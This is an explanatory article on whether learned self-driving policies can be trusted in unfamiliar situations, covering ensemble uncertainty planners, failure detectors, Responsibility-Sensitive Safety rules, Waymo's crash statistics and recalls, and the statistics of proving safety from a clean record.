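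Researchers therefore often train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same job, using different starting values and different random samples of the data. Plentiful data push the networks towards similar answers, so they are more likely to differ where there are no data.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner on this idea and called it robust imitative planning. Each network rates a candidate plan by how likely an expert driver would be to follow it. If q_k(y|x) is the probability density that network k gives to plan y in scene x, the disagreement about that plan is the variance of the ratings across the networks:

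$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

To choose a plan, the planner takes each candidate's worst rating and picks the candidate whose worst rating is highest:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

The full version also favours plans that end near the destination. As an invented example, suppose three networks with no roundabouts in their training rate three ways of entering one, on a scale from 0 to 10:

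| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight over the island | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Turn sharply before the island | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Follow the curve slowly | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |

If the vehicle chooses the plan with the highest average rating, it drives over the island, because two networks rate that plan highly. If it compares the worst rating each plan receives, it takes the slow curve, which no network ranks first but none rates poorly. The variance of the ratings is 14.2 for the first plan and 0.2 for the third, so a detector could also use it to flag the first plan as doubtful.

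Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one CARLA town, then tested the planner on kinds of road that the town did not have. They also tried a single network and two other ways of combining the ratings. These were the success rates, in per cent:

| How the planner rates a plan | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Best rating among several | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
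| Average rating | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Worst rating | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Each figure is based on only 40 to 70 runs, and the differences on the turns are within the margin of error. The roundabout results are more informative. The last three planners all used several networks, so the gap between 6 and 42 per cent probably comes from how they combined the ratings. But even the best of them failed on most of the roundabouts. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum rating still produces a bad plan if every plan is bad.

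For such cases, Filos and colleagues added a version that asks an expert driver to take over when the disagreement passes a threshold, then trains on the expert's driving. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but they warn that this kind of training can make a network forget what it learned earlier.

*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that judges each action by its worst estimated outcome, without a separate alarm for unfamiliar situations. Several models predict what the surrounding traffic will do, and the planner estimates how well each action would turn out under each model. Where data are scarce, the predictions spread out and the worst estimates get worse, so the planner tends to choose cautious actions. The method assumes that a cautious enough action will avoid an accident.

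### Misses and false alarms

More recent work makes it possible to measure both kinds of error. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a small detector that uses a policy's internal signals about other road users, the road and the policy's intended motion. They trained it on the failures of three existing policies in the CARLA simulator to predict whether a collision or serious rule violation would follow within two seconds. They then fixed the alarm threshold and tested the detector on two new sets of routes.

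The detector missed between 28 and 50 per cent of the failures, depending on the policy and the routes. It raised false alarms in 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of the moments that no failure followed. According to the published figures, its warnings came on average about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds before the failure. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared.

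A false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent would be a serious problem for a policy that rarely fails. If a policy failed once in 1,000 hours, the detector would produce about 27 hours of false alarms for every failure and still miss at least a quarter of the failures. The simulated policies failed far more often than that, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in a driverless taxi.

Predicting failure is also a different task from recognising unfamiliarity, because a familiar busy junction can still be dangerous and a car with an unfamiliar paint job is harmless. Liang and colleagues predict failure, which is closer to what matters for safety. But their detector learned from past failures, and a new kind of failure may not produce the same internal signals.

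Driving policies often avoid failure even when their uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network and comparing the results. In about 113,000 simulated drives, the failure rate was 1 per cent in the least uncertain tenth and 15 per cent in the most uncertain tenth. The measure is therefore good at ranking situations by difficulty, but a car that stopped whenever its uncertainty reached the top tenth would stop needlessly 85 per cent of the time.

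*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 most uncertain moments in one CARLA evaluation. Seven involved collisions and nine involved other unsafe driving. In 17 cases the researchers could see no cause for the uncertainty. Most of the rest were ordinary encounters with other road users.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Centaur* (2025) reports results for a detector attached to TransFuser at several thresholds. At the lowest, the detector caught 47 per cent of failures but was right about only 35 per cent of all cases. At the highest, it was right about 71 per cent of cases but caught only 7 per cent of failures. A detector can also wait for more evidence, by watching for a lasting rise in the errors of a model that predicts other road users' movements, but stricter control of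 false alarms often means slower detection (*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, 2026).

Connecting a detector to the brakes can make a policy perform worse. *AutoAgent0* describes a test on Fail2Drive in which a detector slowed the car when the policy's scores for its candidate plans were too close together. The success rate fell from 75 to 60 per cent on familiar routes and from 52.5 to 32.5 per cent on changed ones. In one case, animals crossed the road and the detector never reacted. In another, a pedestrian was in the lane, but the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates the system required, and the car hit the pedestrian. The detector was built as a rival to the paper's own system and each route was run only once, so a better-tuned version might do less harm.

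### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks indicates an unfamiliar situation only if they have learned different things. Filos and colleagues trained each network on a random sample of the same recordings. If those recordings contain no unsigned roadworks, none of the networks was trained on any.

Suppose all three networks have learned that a lane is closed only if there is a sign. At a closure with cones but no sign, each network gives a rating of 9 to the plan to continue in the lane. The variance is zero and the worst rating is 9, so the planner drives into the closed lane without warning. Adding more networks that have learned the same rule would not help.

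Networks trained from different random seeds sometimes learn different rules, as D'Amour and colleagues found, and disagreement within an ensemble can then reveal the problem. This is less likely when one shortcut is much easier to learn than the alternatives. In Bulat and colleagues' blocked-road scenario, two of the three saved versions of PlanT 2.0 never stopped and the third rarely did, so comparing their decisions would have revealed little disagreement. Networks with different sensors, designs or training data should share fewer mistakes. Developers can also add a check that does not depend on what the policy has learned.

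### Checking the plan against a rule

A car that keeps far enough back to stop can avoid hitting an object ahead without identifying it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all then at Mobileye, turned this kind of caution into a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. No rule can guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop other cars from swerving into it.

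The simplest rule gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time, then brakes at b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f from the start. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

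Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. In its own tests of the rule, *AutoAgent0* uses a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The minimum distance is then

$$20+1+\frac{22^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=20+1+60.5-25=56.5\text{ metres}$$

If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. The proof applies equally to a kind of vehicle the policy has never encountered.

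The assumptions about other road users are a compromise between safety and traffic flow. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than it could by braking, and a gap of 56.5 metres may be too short. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would raise the minimum to 81.5 metres, but the researchers note that this would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the assumed values. The rear car also has to know its own braking ability. If a slippery road halves it, the third term doubles to 121 metres.

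The rule also needs the positions and speeds of the objects around the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect any object. When TransFuser++ failed to mark an obstacle clearly visible in its lidar data, a distance rule that relied on the policy's own list of objects would have let the car continue.

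A check must also be able to overrule the policy. In the AutoAgent0 tests, a version of the distance rule called for braking as animals crossed, but the software kept the original plan because that plan had a higher overall score. Adding the rule reduced success on Fail2Drive's familiar routes from 75 to 66.2 per cent, and on its changed routes from 52.5 to 45 per cent. These results reflect how the developers connected the rule to the policy as much as the rule itself.

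In August 2026, Waymo described the separate validation layer in its cars, which can overrule the main system, as a "hard backstop". Unlike the following-distance rule, which is a simple formula, the layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it may have learned blind spots of its own. In its description, Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer steps in or is wrong, and does not say whether it detects objects independently of the main system. If both use the same detections, the layer will miss any object that the main system misses.

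A stricter check does not always make a vehicle more useful, or even safer overall. AutoAgent0 tested its own path checker at different levels of strictness on 34 routes. The loosest setting led to about six collisions, and four drives ran out of time. The chosen setting led to two collisions, and two drives ran out of time. The strictest setting led to no collisions, but 12 drives ran out of time, mostly because the car was standing still.

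### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive fallback. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h but only 12.5 metres from 36 km/h. Slowing also gives the car time to collect more sensor data or run a slower reasoning model. But it is not enough when the car should not proceed, as Waymo's recall over flooded roads showed.

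Stopping for a blocked road works if the car stops in time and the blockage clears. If it doesn't clear, the car needs a way round. In *AutoAgent0*, a policy with path checks and improved detection braked when it had no acceptable path. It completed 74 per cent of the Fail2Drive routes, with 0.05 collisions per route. When it could also creep, reverse or steer around obstacles, it completed 83.4 per cent, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route because moving exposed the car to dangers it had avoided by staying still.

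A stopped car can also endanger others. At the kerb it is mostly harmless, but in a fast lane another driver may hit it, and in a junction it can block an ambulance. The safest place to stop may be some distance away, so the car has to keep driving in a situation it has just classified as too difficult.

With remote assistance, the car can pass a difficult judgement to a person, as Waymo's cars sometimes do at dark traffic lights. This works best when the car has already stopped and the decision can wait. It cannot help when a child runs into the road, and it requires a working connection and someone free to answer.

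An operator can also narrow the operational design domain so that each car does not have to recognise the danger alone, but someone has to do this before the cars encounter the danger.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and left Waymo cars waiting for answers at dark junctions. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped without crossing the junction. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

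The cars had recognised that something was unusual, and their fallback was to request confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars sent them at once.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and the cars normally send 20. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

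The power cut also hit mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of driverless taxis stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire. Such a disaster could cut the cars off from remote staff when help is most needed.

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals, but acknowledged that its cars' delays had added to the congestion. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles. The city's emergency department had advised people to stay at home. Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups, which it said would keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

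Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also said it would revise its confirmation requests to suit a larger fleet, update its emergency procedures and expand its training for emergency crews. Information about power cuts should prevent many unnecessary requests, but it would not help if a different kind of event confused many cars at once. Asking less often also removes some protection, because a car may now cross a junction where a person would have told it to wait.

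## What does the record on public roads show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about 3 serious or fatal ones instead of 58.

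The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. These are the main types that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82 |
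| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 |
| Secondary, after an earlier impact | 55 | 23 | 59 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 |

Nearly half of the improvement comes from junctions, where the software has the advantage of never being distracted by a phone. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

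### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and state estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so the company weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. If m_j is the share of Waymo's miles in district j and h_j is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

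$$H=\sum_j m_j\,h_j$$

This matches the two kinds of driver by place but not by time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

Police never hear about many minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82 per cent.

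Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the first figure.

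The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a stricter comparison, based on claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so Waymo's newer cars explain little of the difference.

The method comes from Waymo's own research and has appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of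 federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. Operators supply the federal data themselves, so outsiders can check Waymo's calculations more easily than the reports behind them.

The reductions have also been steady. Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious crashes after 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction after 220 million, in a comparison that included Atlanta for the first time. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent both times.

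The evidence is strong for ordinary city driving. It does not cover freeways, where Waymo's mileage is still limited, or snowy roads, because the five areas get little snow. Waymo has also driven too few miles to give a separate result for fatal crashes. The figures combine every software version the cars have used, so a problem introduced in one release may barely change the total.

### Tesla and other services

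Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Checking such a claim requires the number of crashes and miles driven, both for the fleet and for human drivers on comparable roads. Published crash counts often leave out the miles. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. That could mean that Waymo's cars crash more often per mile than their rivals, or that they do most of the driving.

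Many of the crashes in such counts are also trivial, because operators must report any contact that causes damage. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

Tesla's record is particularly hard to interpret because most Teslas that use its self-driving software have a person at the wheel, who prevents some crashes and may cause others. Their record therefore measures the software and the driver together. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions 58 incident reports that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's self-driving technology. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, one day after its launch in Austin. Neither fact gives a crash rate, and an investigation opened after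 one day is better evidence of regulators' concern than of the taxi's performance.

Crash rates can also miss failures that affect a whole fleet, because stopped cars can block a city's roads without colliding. In April 2026, at least a hundred taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

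### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to wait for stopped school buses, even though this is one of the most predictable situations in American traffic. A stopped bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and every state requires drivers to wait.

The cars had generally detected the bus. Waymo told NHTSA that they slowed or stopped, then set off again because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up such vehicles, and the feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions sometimes led the software to determine wrongly that a car was blocking the bus. This resembles the seesaw problem, in which a change made for one purpose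 causes a failure elsewhere, although it is unclear from the recall report whether the change involved retraining a network.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars. The fix made waiting for the bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo filed the recall in December. But by 1 December, Austin's school district had counted a twentieth violation, which it said came after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused.

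At least one later failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. The November fix could not have prevented this failure, because the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

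On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix is almost a year. Waymo's driving also increased, from about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation to more than four million.

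Waymo told Reuters that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This suggests that later changes helped, although unrecorded violations don't lead to citations, and schools close for the summer. The last widely reported case in Austin was on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

These cars encountered school buses regularly, but they mishandled a conflict between two sensible aims. The repair for that conflict did not cover every other way a car could pass an extended stop arm.

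In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given how many children are around at drop-off time. A policy can be very good at braking for a pedestrian it has detected and still drive too fast for a street where one is likely to run out.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles as a result and told NHTSA that its software could respond this way on faster roads.

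Waymo's first remedy was to change its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This did not train the cars to handle floods, and Waymo told NHTSA it was still developing a final remedy.

A month later, Waymo cars in Atlanta drove into floodwater. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that one stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. It also reports that another drove a reporter through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, and said it would add software safeguards and limit access to areas prone to flash floods.

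On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, the most on that date since 1918. At least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets, according to the mayor, quoted in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stood in the lane with the shallowest water and blocked other traffic. Another stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and staff needed half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

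Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as apparently unable or unwilling to drive through the water. If the software stopped them to avoid deep water, it had become more cautious since April, and the cars blocked a road instead of risking being swept away. If the water disabled them, the software had made much the same mistake as before.

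Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service is the safest response so far, and it takes the decision away from the cars. Any one car rarely encounters a flood, but a fleet in 15 metropolitan areas encounters them regularly, so they are foreseeable.

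### Closed freeway lanes

The thirteen entries into closed freeways that led to the June 2026 recall happened on just three days. Waymo told NHTSA that one car entered a closure in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, and that seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until someone intervenes, whereas a human driver may read a closure correctly even after another driver has misread it.

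After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. These changes did not work in the Bay Area a month later, where cones marked the closed lanes.

The second repair, which every driverless car had by 29 June, was much broader. The new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down when uncertain could help with many different layouts of signs and cones.

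The June software did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an open freeway would not meet that condition.

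On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the department noted that the new incidents had followed the corrective action taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It called the incidents on Route 101 "largely isolated" and said they had caused no collisions or injuries.

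The cars had been back on freeways for more than four months by then, so they may have mishandled closures less often per mile than in spring. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they did without the freeway mileage and a count of the closures the cars handled correctly.

Roadworks are common on freeways, but driving there without anyone at the wheel was fairly new for Waymo. It opened California's freeways to its robotaxis only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Of the three recurring failures, this one is the closest to a policy encountering a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar setting. It is unclear from Waymo's explanation whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway.

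### Was a learned component at fault?

Public documents seldom show whether learned driving policies can be trusted in situations they were not trained on. NHTSA's recall form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, but it is blank in the reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. The entry is "NR" in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers an earlier recall of cars that ran into chains, gates and similar barriers.

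The descriptions of the defects give some evidence of whether learned components caused them. The school-bus failure began with a change in how the car predicted other road users' behaviour, a task done by neural networks in Waymo's published research. But the error also depended on a feature meant to keep the car from obstructing buses, which engineers may have written by hand. A car might slow for floodwater without stopping because a network had learned to do so, or because someone had set a threshold too high. The remedies don't settle the question either, since developers can change a learned policy's behaviour with a hand-written rule.

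The road record is therefore good evidence about complete vehicles, including their maps, rules and remote staff. The simulator tests are much stronger evidence about learned policies alone, because researchers could remove a sign or a cone and run the same policy again.

### What happens in a new city?

If a policy had learned only the habits of particular streets, one might expect more crashes wherever it had less experience. Waymo's rates by area allow a rough check:

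| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 |

Waymo's cars have driven the fewest miles in Austin and Atlanta, but Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of any of the cities, and Atlanta's is slightly below that of Los Angeles. The percentage reductions are harder to compare between cities because the human benchmark varies, and is more than three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Atlanta therefore shows a larger reduction than Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta. Atlanta's rate is also based on only about seven crashes, so a couple more or fewer would change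 it noticeably.

Waymo also introduces its cars to a new city in stages. They first drive with a specialist at the wheel, then without one for employees, and later for the public. In Houston and Dallas, Waymo carried people from a waiting list for about six months before it opened the service to everyone in August 2026. It treats freeways as a separate step. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because they come only from urban roads that the company had already mapped.

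The crash figures exclude all miles driven with a specialist at the wheel, along with any mistakes made during them. Low crash rates in Austin and Atlanta therefore show that Waymo's whole process for opening a city works, but not how a policy trained in Phoenix would have driven in Atlanta on its first day.

Incidents are harder to compare than crashes. In San Antonio, problems appeared soon after the service began in February 2026. Videos showed cars heading the wrong way, and the flood incident followed in April, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). But cars also stopped on San Francisco's streets in November, after more than 80 million driverless miles there, because that experience had not prepared them for weather the city seldom gets. Austin's many school-bus violations may also partly reflect better evidence,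 because at least some of its buses carry cameras that film passing cars.

Waymo is expanding into places that will be harder tests for its cars. It opened in Denver in September while it was still testing them in snow, and it plans to operate in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left.

### How a good average and repeated failures fit together

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars handled many of the challenging situations that people meet. This holds for the situations in which people are often hurt. Human drivers injure one another mostly through ordinary mistakes at junctions, in queues and at crossings, and a car that always pays attention can avoid a large share of those crashes. But people rarely get hurt because a driver failed to understand a traffic break, so a car could misunderstand every one it met and still keep nearly all of its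 safety advantage.

Crash counts also leave out unsafe decisions that don't end in a collision. Austin has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five areas and no serious-injury crashes, yet its school district recorded at least 20 illegal passes of school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour behind the December recall had caused no collisions, but that is only partly reassuring, because in one case a student was still in the road.

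Waymo's comparison leaves out freeway crashes, so its results would have been the same even if each of the thirteen freeway entries in the June recall had seriously injured a road worker. If the comparison had included freeway crashes but was otherwise the same, those injuries would have changed the main statistic, the reduction in injury crashes, only from 82 to 81 per cent, but the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95 to about 72 per cent.

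## How much can a good record prove about situations not yet met?

How much a clean record proves about a situation depends on how often the cars have been in it. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and still meet some kinds of situation only two or three times.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy meets one kind of situation n times, and each time it fails with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take as the upper limit the value of p that would make a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

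$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good when n is more than about 30. After 300 clean encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. The policy may fail much less often than that, but one that failed more than 1 per cent of the time would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

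*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treats each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. In the report's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet now drives more than four million miles a week and would cover the distance in under 16 months.

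Passing this test also takes luck, because even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving the difference. At four million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to prove the same difference in injuries. Waymo's record can therefore support a claim about injuries long before it can support one about deaths.

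### One situation at a time

The same formula applies to a single type of situation if we count encounters instead of miles. Suppose a fleet drives 170 million miles and never fails in any of the situations below. The mileage and frequencies are invented round numbers, because companies do not publish how often their cars meet each type of situation.

| How often the cars meet the situation | Expected encounters | Upper limit on the chance of failure (%) |
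|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles | 170,000 | 0.002 |
| Once per million miles | 170 | 1.8 |
| Once per 10 million miles | 17 | 16 |
| Once per 50 million miles | About 3 | 63 |
| Never so far | 0 | No limit |

With three encounters, the approximation 3/n gives a useless upper limit of 100 per cent on the failure rate, so the table uses the exact formula. A policy that failed 63 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of handling all three without failing. For a situation the cars have never met, the record is compatible with a policy that fails every time.

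The limits are much closer together when expressed as failures per mile. A situation that arises once per 1,000 miles or once per million miles could cause at most 1.8 failures per 100 million miles, and one that arises once per 50 million miles could cause at most 1.3. The record therefore puts a much tighter limit on what each type of situation adds to the overall failure rate than on the risk of failure when the rarest type occurs.

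An operator can at least estimate how often its cars will meet something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types met exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a log of 1,000 unusual events contains 100 types that appear only once, about 10 per cent of the next unusual events should be of a type that is not in the log. The estimate depends on how narrowly the types are defined, and it does not indicate how the policy will respond to new ones.

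### Changed software, new roads and repeated encounters

Soon after the RAND report came out, an engineer on a system safety mailing list calculated from one of its graphs that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

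New areas break that condition. Suppose a type of situation arises once per 50 million miles in the cities where a fleet built its record, but once per 10,000 miles in a snowier city. The record is compatible with a failure probability of up to 63 per cent in that situation, which would mean up to 63 failures per million miles in the new city.

Software updates break the assumption that p stays the same. If a company's cars drive four million miles a week and it updates their software every month, each version is driven for about 17 million miles. The cars then encounter a situation that arises once per million miles only about 17 times per version, and the limit rises from 1.8 to 16 per cent. Some of the older evidence would still apply if an update changed only the map display, for example, but it can be hard to tell in advance which behaviour an update will affect. Waymo's cars began passing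 stopped school buses after a change to how they predicted other road users' intentions.

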